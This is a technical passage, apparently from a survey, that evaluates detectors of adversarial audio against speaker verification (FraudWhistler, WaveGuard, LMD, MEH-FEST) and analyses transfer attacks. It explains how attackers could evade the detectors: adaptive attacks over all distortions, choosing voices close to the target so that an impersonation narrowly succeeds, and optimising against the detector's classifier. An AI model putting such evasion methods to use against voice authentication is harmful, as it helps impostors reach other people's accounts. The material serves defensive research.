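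The copies are less varied than they appear from the list. FLAC is lossless, so the distortion in the codec copy must come from the reduction to 8 bits, which makes that copy close to a quantised one. This similarity may be why the two distortions had nearly the same gaps in the screening test.

An ordinary support vector machine learns a boundary between two classes from examples of both. The one-class version sees examples of only one class and learns a boundary around them. With the radial basis function kernel that FraudWhistler uses, the decision depends on

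g(v) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here v is the feature vector of the new recording, and the vᵢ are feature vectors from genuine training recordings. Each exponential is close to 1 when v is near vᵢ and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, and γ sets how quickly it falls. Training determines the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. If g(v) is negative, the detector flags the new recording as too unlike the genuine ones. The distortions and the classifier together take about 3.4 milliseconds per recording.

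### What the reported accuracies count

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on VCTK, a collection of recordings of 110 English speakers reading newspaper sentences. They chose ten speakers as users to protect and enrolled each with ten recordings. They used another 70 recordings per user to train the classifier and 30 per user as genuine test trials, 300 in total. For each user, ten other speakers acted as attackers, with one recording each. Applying five attack algorithms to these 100 recordings produced 500 adversarial trials.

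Three of the algorithms were PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step where PGD takes many. The fourth hides the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, and the fifth computes a universal perturbation that an attacker can add to anyone's speech. The attacker had white-box access to the recogniser, ECAPA-TDNN, but did not know about the detector.

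In verification, FraudWhistler flagged 87.8% of the adversarial recordings, while the detector and recogniser together stopped 97.6%. The second figure is higher because it includes attacks that the detector missed but the recogniser rejected. Even with no detector, 16.6% of the adversarial recordings failed to fool the recogniser. Together, these percentages imply the following counts:

| Adversarial recordings | Flagged | Not flagged |
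|---|---|---|
| Fooled the recogniser | 405 | 12 |
| Did not fool the recogniser | 34 | 49 |

FraudWhistler flagged 97% of the attacks that worked but only 41% of those that didn't. This makes sense for a model-querying detector, because when a perturbation barely moves the score, the distortions have little to undo.

The 98.7% detection accuracy in the paper's abstract is the average share of attacks that the detector and recogniser together stopped, across verification and the two kinds of identification. The detector alone averaged 89.3%.

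With FraudWhistler in place, the verification system accepted 94.33% of genuine recordings, down from 99.67% without it. Rejecting roughly one rightful user in twenty is a serious drawback for a service whose callers are nearly all honest. Wang and colleagues report only this one setting, so it isn't clear how many attacks FraudWhistler would catch at the false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% used in the vocoder and codec studies. The genuine test recordings also came from the same ten people whose speech had trained the classifier, so newly enrolled users could see more false alarms.

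Another experiment compared the full design with a simpler version that used one setting per distortion and no summary statistics. In verification, the full version stopped 98.2% of attacks, compared with 96.2% for the simpler one, and accepted slightly more genuine recordings. In open-set identification, it flagged 94.6% of adversarial recordings, compared with 86.6%. In closed-set identification, it flagged fewer, 84.4% compared with 88.4%, although both versions stopped every attack. Most of the detector's performance therefore comes from using several distortions, and the extra settings and statistics add a few points.

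### WaveGuard and temporal dependency

Wang and colleagues compared FraudWhistler with two detectors from speech recognition. One of them, WaveGuard, transforms the audio once and compares the transcripts of the original and transformed versions. It flags the recording if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a threshold. This rate is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In speech recognition, Hussain and colleagues measured WaveGuard's detection accuracy at 95% to 100% against three attacks that aimed for a chosen phrase, and 83% to 92% against a universal perturbation that only garbled the transcript.

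The temporal dependency method checks a recording without distorting it. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) transcribed the first part of a recording on its own and compared the result with the same part of the full transcript. Genuine speech gives similar text both times. An attacker usually computes a perturbation that makes the whole recording transcribe as one target sentence, so the first part alone may not produce the start of that sentence. The method reached AUCs of about 0.93 on two speech collections. Hussain and colleagues report that later researchers designed attacks that evaded it every time.

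| Task | Detector | Adversarial audio flagged | Attacks stopped | Genuine audio accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | None | – | 16.6% | 99.67% |
| Verification | FraudWhistler | 87.8% | 97.6% | 94.33% |
| Verification | WaveGuard | 80.6% | 80.6% | 92.00% |
| Verification | Temporal dependency | 43.6% | 58.6% | 94.67% |
| Closed-set identification | None | – | 23.4% | 100% |
| Closed-set identification | FraudWhistler | 86.2% | 100% | 94.33% |
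| Closed-set identification | WaveGuard | 69.0% | 90.8% | 96.00% |
| Closed-set identification | Temporal dependency | 45.6% | 64.4% | 92.00% |
| Open-set identification | None | – | 17.2% | 100% |
| Open-set identification | FraudWhistler | 94.0% | 98.4% | 92.67% |
| Open-set identification | WaveGuard | 86.0% | 86.0% | 94.67% |
| Open-set identification | Temporal dependency | 49.6% | 61.4% | 93.33% |

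In verification, FraudWhistler beat WaveGuard on all three measures. It flagged about seven percentage points more of the attacks, and its lead in stopping them was larger. WaveGuard flagged and stopped the same share of attacks, 80.6%, so every recording it missed had fooled the recogniser. Of the 61 recordings FraudWhistler missed, only 12 had fooled the recogniser.

A system protected by WaveGuard stopped more than 90% of attacks by FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method, but fewer than 80% of masked and universal attacks. Across these five algorithms, results varied by 76 percentage points with temporal dependency and 36.7 with WaveGuard, but by only 3.7 with FraudWhistler. This consistency supports using several distortions, since the defender can't know which algorithm an attacker will choose.

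The comparison is less informative about temporal dependency, because a speaker recogniser doesn't produce a transcript. A person's identity is the same throughout a recording, and a perturbation that pushes the whole recording towards another speaker probably pushes its first half in the same direction. The results for the first half and the whole recording would then agree, so the detector would have no discrepancy to detect.

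### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

Wang and colleagues also tested 3,000 over-the-air attacks, playing adversarial recordings through a portable loudspeaker and recording them on smartphones. They varied the distance, the background noise and the phone. FraudWhistler and the recogniser together stopped at least 97% of attacks at every distance and more than 96% on every phone. In a fairly quiet room, with background noise of 40 dB, they stopped more than 98%.

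These tests report only the share of attacks stopped, so they don't isolate the detector's contribution. At a noise level of 60 dB, the recogniser alone stopped at least 95% of attacks, because the noise had already disrupted the perturbations. The results in quiet conditions are more informative about the detector, but even for those, the study doesn't report how often FraudWhistler flagged genuine speech after playback and re-recording. An operator therefore can't estimate from the study how many false alarms to expect from a smart speaker across a room.

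### Moving the trained detector to another recogniser

Score-change detectors need a new detection threshold for each recogniser, so other model-querying detectors may also work poorly when moved from one recogniser to another. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained FraudWhistler's classifier on scores from one recogniser, then used it with another without retuning. The three recognisers were ECAPA-TDNN, the older X-vector design and GE2E, which a publicly available voice-encoding package uses.

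The classifier trained with ECAPA-TDNN stopped more than 94% of attacks on all three recognisers, with a mean of 96.7% and a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. The classifier trained with GE2E stopped less than 90% on each, including GE2E itself, and did worst on X-vector. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GE2E's embeddings, which they consider worse at capturing a speaker's characteristics. If genuine scores move erratically under distortion, the classifier needs a wide boundary to include them, and more attacks fall inside it.

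This is the best evidence that a detector can query the recogniser and still be portable. What FraudWhistler learned about stable and unstable scores seems to carry over between recognisers. A plausible reason is that all three recognisers compare voices in a similar way, so a successful attack makes the score collapse similarly when the audio changes.

However, the transfer test reports only the share of attacks stopped, not the share of genuine recordings accepted. A classifier that flagged every recording would stop 100% of attacks. If the new recogniser's scores vary more under distortion than those of the recogniser used in training, false alarms could rise without affecting the reported result.

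An operator can avoid much of this risk by retraining the classifier, since this needs only genuine recordings and their scores. Wang and colleagues' code comes with instructions for deployment on a new recogniser. Retraining requires much less access to the recogniser than training *LMD*'s mask does.

### When the recogniser returns only a decision

To test FraudWhistler without access to scores, Wang and colleagues replaced each score difference with 1 if the distortion changed the recogniser's decision and 0 if it didn't. The rest of the detector stayed the same.

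According to the paper's table, this version flagged 98.2% of adversarial recordings in verification, but the share of genuine recordings accepted fell to 31.11%. The paper's text instead gives 31.11% as the share of attacks stopped. The table must be right, because every flagged attack counts as stopped, so the share stopped can't be lower than the share flagged. This version is unusable in verification because it would turn away more than two thirds of genuine users.

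Identification suffered much less, with the decision-only version accepting 87.22% of genuine recordings in the closed-set task and 90.89% in the open-set task. Open-set identification also applies an acceptance threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain the collapse in verification. The classifier may be part of the cause. When every difference is 0 or 1, many genuine recordings have the same feature vector, so a small shift in the classifier's boundary accepts or rejects all of them together.

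The later *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that additional queries can make up for missing scores. It detects backdoors, a different threat in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a hidden trigger sound later controls its output. The detector applies 11 distortions to the recording and also mixes it with other people's speech 15 times, at three strengths. It records whether each distortion changes the model's decision and what fraction of the mixtures at each strength change it. These fractions provide some of the graded information that a single yes-or-no answer lacks.

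STEP reached an average EER of 4.54% over seven backdoor attacks on a speaker identification model, and 1.2% in a verification test with one attack. When its developers replaced the X-vector model with ECAPA-TDNN and retrained the classifiers on genuine audio, the average EER was 3.59%. These rates don't apply to adversarial audio, because a backdoor trigger is built into the model and can keep working through heavy distortion, unlike most adversarial perturbations. The results do show that a detector can work in verification using only the model's decisions, though it needs more than twenty additional queries per recording.

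### An attacker who knows all six distortions

The adaptive attacker in Wang and colleagues' last experiment knows the whole detector and looks for a perturbation δ that fools the recogniser on the received recording and on every kind of distorted copy. The attack minimises

L(x + δ) + Σᵢ cᵢ L(Rᵢ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ε

L is small when the recogniser identifies the audio as the target speaker, Rᵢ is the i-th of the six distortions, and the constants cᵢ weight the distortions. Noise, echo and the removal of random stretches or bands differ from run to run, so the attacker averages over many random versions.

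The attack's success rate against the protected system reached about 75% once the perturbation was large enough to bring the signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB. Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations this strong are not a practical threat because people can hear them. They asked 31 volunteers to judge 60 recordings each, at smaller values of ε. As the perturbations grew louder, the listeners identified more of them and the protected system stopped fewer. The listeners and the system were equally accurate at 84%, which the paper presents as FraudWhistler's worst case.

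Accuracy is lower for any louder perturbation, so 84% is the worst case only if somebody is listening and would act if they suspected an attack. That may be true of a smart speaker in a shared room, but not of an audio file sent straight to a bank's server. The listening test probably also overstates how well the volunteers could detect attacks, because all 60 recordings were adversarial and a person who answered "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often listeners would suspect genuine speech.

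The attack could also be stronger. It is designed to make the recogniser accept every distorted copy, but it doesn't account for the classifier that makes the final judgement. Scores for genuine speech change somewhat under distortion, so an attacker would do better to imitate that pattern than to push every score towards the target. The function g(v) is smooth, so an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters could add it directly to the attack's calculation.

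## What happens to the score change when the attack was made on another recogniser

Most of the high detection rates so far come from tests where the attacker computed the perturbation on the same recogniser that the detector protects. Attackers outside the laboratory often lack this access and must use a surrogate. A perturbation tuned to the surrogate may change the deployed recogniser's score only slightly, and removing it would then also change the score only slightly. A score-change detector flags large changes, so it would miss such a recording.

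In their over-the-air study, Wang and colleagues argue against detectors that query the recogniser. They regard attacks made on a surrogate recogniser as the usual case in practice, and attribute the attacks that a vocoder detector missed in their tests to the mismatch between recognisers.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a small score change also means that the attack had little effect on the deployed recogniser. Missing the attack is harmful only if that small effect was enough to get the attacker accepted.

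### The same problem in image research

Image researchers ran into this problem earlier. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, retested three established detectors that depend on the protected model. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) measures how an image's internal activations are spaced relative to those of neighbouring images. MD (Mahalanobis distance) measures how far the activations lie from typical ones. SID (sensitivity inconsistency detector) compares the model with a second classifier that has a different decision boundary.

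Gao and colleagues trained each detector on attacks computed against the protected model, a ResNet18 network that classifies small colour photographs. They then tested the detectors on attacks computed against other models, some of which had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples to resist them.

The paper also introduces its own detector, FRD, which reconstructs the image and measures how much the activations change. One version takes the activations from the protected model, and the other from a separate pre-trained model. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten categories. The two FRD rows are for the variant that reconstructs the strength of each frequency in the image.

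| Detector | Source of activations | Attack from the protected model | From one ordinary model | From two ordinary models | From one adversarially trained model | From two adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Protected model | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MD | Protected model | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| SID | Protected model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
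| FRD, base | Protected model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| FRD, online | Another model | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

All three established detectors performed worse when the attack came from another model, and against two adversarially trained models they were close to chance. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the detectors relying too heavily on the protected model, which supplies both the training attacks and the activations.

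The FRD results support part of that explanation. Replacing the protected model's activations helped on CIFAR-10, especially against attacks from two models. The replacement had the same architecture as one of the surrogates, which could have given it an advantage. However, a different replacement, ResNet34, also reached 0.94 against two ordinary models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the base version did slightly better than the online version against both pairs of surrogates. The online version's AUC on CIFAR-10 still fell from 0.93 to 0.65, so a detector that avoids the protected model's activations can still generalise poorly.

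These detectors learned from examples how attacks change a network's activations, and an attack made on another model can change them differently. A score-change detector instead measures how far the deployed recogniser's score moves, which requires no training on attacks. Any successful impersonation has to move that score past the acceptance threshold.

### How unevenly attacks transfer between recognisers

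AdvSV 2.0, the collection of adversarial speech that Wang and colleagues released with their study, shows how often a perturbation computed on one recogniser fools another. They used three recognisers that start from hand-designed acoustic features (ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector system and a ResNet) and one, RawNet3, that learns its features directly from the waveform. The attacker ran PGD for at most 20 steps, computing the perturbation on one surrogate recogniser in half of the experiments and on three together in the other half.

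The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker supplied the audio as a digital file:

| Surrogate | RawNet3 as target | ECAPA-TDNN as target | ResNet as target | X-vector as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 100 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 72.0 | 100 | 49.1 | 78.2 |
| ResNet | 36.9 | 41.8 | 100 | 62.4 |
| X-vector | 51.1 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 100 |
| All except RawNet3 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
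| All except ECAPA-TDNN | 100 | 70.3 | 100 | 100 |
| All except ResNet | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |
| All except x-vector | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.2 |

Every attack succeeded on the surrogate it was computed on. Attacks computed on a single surrogate fooled other recognisers between 11.2% and 78.2% of the time, averaging about 45%. Transfer also depends on direction. Attacks computed on ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 72% of the time, but attacks computed on RawNet3 fooled ECAPA-TDNN only 14.3% of the time. Perturbations made for RawNet3 may exploit its learned waveform features, which the other three recognisers don't share.

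Using three surrogates raised the success rate on the remaining recogniser to between 66.7% and 88.9%, on average 14.5 percentage points higher than using the best single surrogate for each target. A perturbation made to fool three different recognisers is less likely to depend on features specific to one of them.

Other studies found much weaker transfer. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary transfer attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time on most targets, even when the surrogate had the same architecture, training data, acoustic features and scoring method. In *LMD*, transfer attacks succeeded at most 23% of the time. The size of the perturbation probably explains part of the difference. AdvSV 2.0 allowed a change of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 330 in 16-bit audio units, while the largest bound for the BIM attacks in *LMD* was 200.

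Chen and colleagues' attack, QFA2SR, is much more effective. It needs no queries to compute the perturbation. It combines several surrogates, uses objectives chosen for transfer, and distorts the audio during the calculation so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact details. It impersonated the chosen speaker in 89.6% of attempts on Microsoft Azure and 96% on Jingdong, another commercial service. When played over the air, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. An operator therefore can't assume that attacks computed on a surrogate will be weak.

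### The smallest score change a successful attack can cause

Let s₀ = f(e, x) be the score of the original recording and s₁ = f(e, x + δ) the score of the adversarial one. Suppose for now that rebuilding removes the perturbation completely and doesn't damage the voice, so the rebuilt copy scores s₀. The score change is then

d = |s₁ − s₀|

An impersonation succeeds only if the original score was below the acceptance threshold and the new score reaches it, so s₀ < τ ≤ s₁. It follows that

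d = s₁ − s₀ ≥ τ − s₀

A successful attack must therefore change the score by at least the acceptance threshold minus the clean score. If θ is the detection threshold, the detector misses the attack only when d ≤ θ. Combining the two conditions gives τ − s₀ ≤ θ, or

s₀ ≥ τ − θ

The detector can therefore miss a successful impersonation only if the original recording was already within θ of acceptance. This holds however the attacker computed the perturbation, on a surrogate or otherwise, because the condition depends only on the deployed recogniser's scores. By the same reasoning, when an attack locks out a rightful user, the detector can miss it only if the user's clean score was less than θ above the acceptance threshold.

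A lower detection threshold leaves fewer recordings open to undetected attack, but the operator can lower it only if rebuilding a genuine recording barely changes its score. In the codec study by Chen and colleagues, score changes for genuine recordings were close to zero with the best codecs, while those for white-box attacks peaked at around 0.3 to 0.4.

The success rates in AdvSV 2.0 imply that many transferred perturbations raised the score substantially. Attacks computed on ECAPA-TDNN succeeded against the x-vector system 78.2% of the time. At most half of the original impostor recordings scored above their median, so at least 28.2% of all the attacks succeeded from a clean score at or below it. Each of these raised the score by at least the distance from that median to the acceptance threshold. That distance was probably large, because the x-vector system separated speakers well, with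 an EER of 1.45% on this speech.

That conclusion does not follow for attacks computed on RawNet3 and used against ResNet, because only 11.2% of them succeeded, and all of those could have had scores close to the threshold before the attack.

AdvSV 2.0 may also have kept score changes small because its attack on a single surrogate stops as soon as that surrogate accepts the recording. This would reduce the score change even when the surrogate and the deployed recogniser are the same. The steps were large, about 16 in 16-bit units, so some recordings may have overshot the threshold by a wide margin. Still, Wang and colleagues can't attribute every small score change to the switch between recognisers.

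### Three illustrative cases

The numbers in this table are invented. The acceptance threshold is 0.30, the detection threshold is 0.20, and rebuilding removes the perturbation completely.

| Case | Clean score | Score after the attack | Score after rebuilding | Score change | Recogniser | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Accepts | Flags | Attack stopped |
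| Failed transfer attack | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Rejects | Misses | No harm |
| Narrow success | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | Accepts | Misses | Impostor admitted |

The strong attack raises the score by 0.40, twice the detection threshold. The attacker could have made it on the deployed recogniser or on a surrogate from which it transferred well.

In the failed transfer attack, the score rises by only 0.07. The detector misses it, but the recogniser rejects the recording anyway.

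The attack that narrowly succeeded is the dangerous case. The impostor's voice already scored 0.22, so an increase of 0.11 was enough for acceptance but too small for detection. With these thresholds, the detector is certain to catch a successful attack only if the clean score was below 0.10. If better rebuilding let the operator lower the detection threshold to 0.05, the detector would catch this attack and could miss a successful one only if the clean score was from 0.25 up to 0.30.

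An attacker with many source recordings could produce narrow successes deliberately, by choosing the voice that a surrogate recogniser scores closest to the target speaker and then adding a perturbation. If the surrogate and the deployed recogniser rank voices similarly, the chosen voice also starts with a higher score on the deployed one, so a weaker perturbation would be enough.

### When rebuilding leaves part of the attack behind

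The derivation assumes complete removal, which real rebuilding methods don't achieve. Suppose that a fraction k of the attack's effect on the score survives rebuilding. Ignoring any damage to the voice, the rebuilt copy scores s₀ + k(s₁ − s₀), and the score change shrinks to

d = (1 − k)(s₁ − s₀)

A successful attack is then certain to exceed the detection threshold only if

s₀ < τ − θ / (1 − k)

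With the thresholds from the invented cases, removing the attack's effect completely lets the detector catch every successful attack that starts from a clean score below 0.10. If a quarter of the effect survives, that limit falls to about 0.03. If half survives, it falls to −0.10, and even an impostor whose voice has nothing in common with the rightful user's could get through. In that case, an attack that raises the score from 0.05 to 0.40 would leave a rebuilt score of 0.225. The score change would be 0.175, which is too small for the detector to flag.

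In the white-box tests, much of an attack's effect could survive when the audio was rebuilt. On the faintest attacks in the codec study, the recogniser's EER was still 15.84% after rebuilding with DAC and 30.37% after the vocoder, compared with less than 3.5% on genuine audio. At a perturbation bound of 15, it was 40.75% after DAC. DAC still caught nearly all of those attacks, probably because they had moved the score so far that removing part of the effect still produced a large change. A transfer attack that only just succeeds moves the score much less, so removing part of its effect would produce a smaller change.

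Rebuilding the audio with a vocoder removes some perturbations more completely than others. In *LMD*, the vocoder lowered ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 98.40% to 11.80% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the recogniser. Under 200-step BIM, the EER fell only from 100% to 70.80%. The assumption that rebuilding removes the whole perturbation is therefore more accurate for faint perturbations, but attackers who rely on transfer may need stronger ones.

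The methods that improve transfer could make removal even harder. While computing a perturbation, QFA2SR adds noise and echo, changes the speed, and removes stretches of time or frequency. FraudWhistler uses several of the same distortions to detect attacks. If a perturbation is designed to withstand them, the score would probably change less when the detector applies them. The perturbation might also survive a vocoder or codec better, but that would need testing.

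### How score-change detectors performed against transfer attacks

*LMD* tested this directly by computing attacks on one of its two recognisers and using them against the other. FraudWhistler's transfer test, by contrast, moved the trained detector to another recogniser. The table compares detection EERs from *LMD* for 50-step BIM:

| Rebuilding method | ECAPA-TDNN, white-box | ECAPA-TDNN, transfer | Fast-ResNet34, white-box | Fast-ResNet34, transfer |
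|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | 1.3% | 43.8% | 1.7% | 44.8% |
| Near-binary mask | 0.8% | 42.0% | 1.5% | 39.6% |
| Mask with continuous weights | 4.1% | 36.3% | 8.8% | 36.9% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel-spectrogram | 2.5% | 54.1% | 2.4% | 46.7% |

Detectors that had been almost perfect became little better than guessing. Griffin-Lim's EER of 54.1% is worse than chance, meaning adversarial recordings tended to show smaller score changes than genuine ones. The genuine recordings contained equally strong white noise, so a perturbation that doesn't transfer seems to affect the recogniser no more than ordinary noise.

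*LMD* attributes most of the poor performance to failed attacks, and repeats the test on ECAPA-TDNN with only the successful attacks. For 20-step BIM, the EER fell from 47.3% to 42.0% for the vocoder, from 47.6% to 32.0% for the near-binary mask, and from 40.0% to 22.0% for the continuous mask. Failed attacks were clearly part of the problem, but these rates are still far too high for deployment. In the white-box version of the test, with 50-step BIM, the EERs on successful attacks ranged from 0.84% to 3.55%.

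The successful transfer attacks in *LMD* crossed the acceptance threshold only slightly, as the derivation predicts when transfer is weak. If a perturbation can raise a score by only 0.05, it can succeed only on recordings that started within 0.05 of acceptance, and all its successes will show small score changes. These narrow successes can make up most of the successful attacks even if they are rare among all attacks.

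Probably few of the attacks succeeded. All three EERs on successful 20-step attacks are multiples of 2%, which would fit about 50 successes in the 1,000 attacks. With so few successes, each EER could be off by ten percentage points or more. The recogniser alone would also have stopped about 95% of the attacks.

These results are the strongest evidence against querying, because the detectors missed many attacks that had worked. But the attacks transferred weakly overall, so the results don't show how the same detectors would perform against the much more successful attacks in AdvSV 2.0 or QFA2SR. Those attacks must have moved many scores further, which should make them easier to detect if rebuilding removes enough of the perturbation.

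### Flagging every altered file or stopping every successful attack

The argument against querying is correct if the operator wants the detector to flag every altered file, because a perturbation that has little effect on the recogniser gives a score-change detector little to measure. If the operator only wants to stop every successful attack, failed transfers don't matter, and the detector is weak only against attacks that narrowly succeed or that survive rebuilding.

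The two aims need different measurements. In 2017, *Feature Squeezing* reported results for successful and failed adversarial images separately. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* reports both the share of adversarial recordings a detector flags and the share of attacking impostors who get past the detector and recogniser together. At a 1% false alarm rate, its vocoder detector flagged 97.51% of adversarial recordings, and 0.89% of attacking impostors got through. At a 0.01% false alarm rate, it flagged 86.33%, and 13.19% got through.

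Those were white-box attacks, nearly all of which succeeded, so the two measurements mostly agree. They can differ widely for transfer attacks. When Wang and colleagues used RawNet3 as the surrogate against ResNet, 88.8% of the attacks failed. A detector that flagged none of the attacks would have a miss rate of 100%, but the recogniser would accept only 11.2% of the impostors.

This affects how to read their criticism of score-change detection. The vocoder detector they tested used a ResNet recogniser. Across all eight rows of the AdvSV 2.0 table, about 28% of attacks failed against ResNet on average, and playing the audio through a loudspeaker raised that figure by only about three percentage points. The detector missed 30% of all the recordings, but many of those may therefore have been harmless. Checking this would require counting how many of the missed recordings ResNet accepted.

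An operator who mainly wants to keep impostors out could also use the rebuilt score in the final decision. In the invented example of a narrow success, the rebuilt copy scored 0.22, so a system that required both versions to reach 0.30 would reject it. If rebuilding removed the attack completely, this rule would stop every successful impersonation, however small the score change. But it would also reject rightful users whose scores fell below the threshold after rebuilding. The ensemble method in the 2023 study avoids this by using only the original score once a recording has passed the detector, but it therefore lets narrow successes through.

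Failed attacks can still be worth detecting. A burst of them may mean somebody is testing perturbations against a bank's system, and an investigator may need to know whether a recording has been altered even if the attack failed. The recogniser's score is poor evidence of either, so the operator needs a detector that looks for traces of the perturbation in the audio.

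## Measuring high-frequency energy in the pauses of speech

A perturbation that hardly changes the recogniser's score still changes the waveform, and the change is easiest to find where the recording contains almost nothing else. While a speaker pauses, the recording has very little energy above 7 kHz. White noise has the same average energy at every frequency and every moment, so a perturbation that resembles it stands out there. Zesheng Chen (2022) used this to build a detector called MEH-FEST, described in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*. It reduces each recording to one number and compares it with a threshold. It has no neural network and needs neither the recogniser nor examples of attacks.

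### The energy of the quietest frame

MEH-FEST starts with the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short frames and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each frame:

X(m, k) = Σₙ x(n + mH) w(n) exp(−2πikn/N), for n from 0 to N − 1

Here x is the sequence of audio samples, m is the frame number and k is the frequency bin. Each frame contains N samples and starts H samples after the previous one. The window w usually fades each frame in and out so the cut edges don't create false high frequencies. The energy in frame m and frequency bin k is |X(m, k)|².

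The detector adds up the energy above 7 kHz in each frame and keeps the smallest total:

E = minₘ Σₖ |X(m, k)|², summed over the bins above 7 kHz

Audio in this research is usually sampled 16,000 times a second, which captures frequencies up to 8 kHz, so the sum covers the top eighth of the spectrum.

Consonants such as "s" and "f" are rich in high frequencies, so an average over the whole recording would depend heavily on what the person said. Taking the minimum avoids this by selecting the quietest frame, which is normally in a pause. Measuring only high frequencies also reduces the influence of hum, traffic and distant voices, which are strongest at low frequencies.

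To set the threshold, the operator computes E for a collection of trusted genuine recordings and takes their mean μ and standard deviation s:

D = μ + 3s

The detector flags a recording if E is greater than the threshold D, which was 1.52 × 10⁻⁴ in Zesheng Chen's experiments. In the paper's example, an attack raised the high-frequency energy of one frame from 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 700. If this frame is the quietest in both recordings, E is about one-twentieth of D for the original and about 37 times D for the adversarial version.

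Unlike the vocoder detector's threshold, D isn't set for a chosen false alarm rate. Three standard deviations above the mean gives a false alarm rate of about 0.13% if E follows a normal distribution, but the rate could be as high as 10% for an arbitrary distribution. The normal assumption is doubtful because energies cannot be negative and a few noisy recordings can have very large ones.

### The faintest perturbation it should detect

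Before MEH-FEST, Chang, Zesheng Chen and colleagues (2021) examined a perturbation made by the score-based attack FakeBob in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*. Although the attack had computed the perturbation to fool the recogniser, it had roughly the same strength throughout the spectrogram, much like white noise.

If the perturbation really is white noise, its effect on E follows from its loudness. Suppose its samples are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the Fourier sum, the products of different samples then average to zero, and only the squares remain. Every frequency bin receives the same expected energy:

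σ² Σₙ w(n)²

With K bins above 7 kHz, the expected energy in that band is K times as large. Speech adds almost nothing in a pause, so E should exceed D once σ reaches about

σ_D = √(D / (K Σₙ w(n)²))

For the threshold in the paper, this gives σ_D = 2.72 × 10⁻⁴ on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. The energy grows with the square of σ, so the adversarial frame in the example corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0017. That is consistent with the bound of 0.002 that Chang and colleagues used for FakeBob.

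The formula does not use the recogniser, and it does not distinguish a computed perturbation from harmless noise of the same loudness. Unlike the vocoder detector, MEH-FEST should flag any white noise with a standard deviation above about 0.00027. It would therefore probably fail in the *LMD* experiments, where the genuine recordings contained white noise as strong as the perturbations.

Work on speech recognition supports using high frequencies and pauses for detection. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, trained a neural network to separate genuine from adversarial audio, using different summaries of the spectrum. On white-box attacks, the usual summary, which gives most detail to low frequencies, reached an AUC of 0.941. A reversed summary, which gives most detail to high frequencies, reached 0.980.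 With the reversed summary, a network trained and tested only on the parts without speech reached 0.993, while one trained and tested only on speech reached 0.944.

### Near-perfect results on FakeBob, much weaker ones elsewhere

Zesheng Chen tested the detector on two older kinds of recogniser. One describes each speaker's acoustic features with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. The other condenses a recording into an i-vector, a forerunner of today's neural embeddings.

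MEH-FEST flagged none of 120 genuine recordings. It missed one of 1,872 adversarial recordings made against the GMM recogniser, and none of those made against the i-vector recogniser. Processing took 3.37 milliseconds. MEH-FEST used the same threshold for both recognisers.

The test had only nine speakers, and every attack came from the FakeBob family. There were no false alarms on the 120 genuine recordings, but with so few recordings the actual false alarm rate could still be about 2.5%. The highest value of E among those recordings was 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, less than 1% below the threshold. That is also about 20 times the energy of the original frame in the example, so the energy varies a great deal between genuine recordings. Some had audible background noise, which may explain the high values.

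A later comparison by Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, suggests that the choice of attack matters more than the choice of recogniser. They tested MEH-FEST and the vocoder detector on an x-vector recogniser and AudioNet, a small convolutional network, using recordings from 251 speakers. Their draft's table only numbers the detectors, but the text shows which is which. The table's figures are apparently AUCs, and the draft doesn't define its two test settings.

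| Attack | MEH-FEST, first setting | MEH-FEST, second setting | Vocoder, first setting | Vocoder, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| PGD | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

MEH-FEST was better than the vocoder detector on FakeBob and clearly worse on the other three attacks, probably because the attacks find their perturbations differently. FakeBob adds white noise to the recording many times, observes how the score changes, and combines the noise samples into an estimate of the best direction. This combination still looks like white noise. The other three attacks calculate the direction from the recogniser's parameters, so their perturbations can concentrate on the frequencies and moments that the recogniser relies on.

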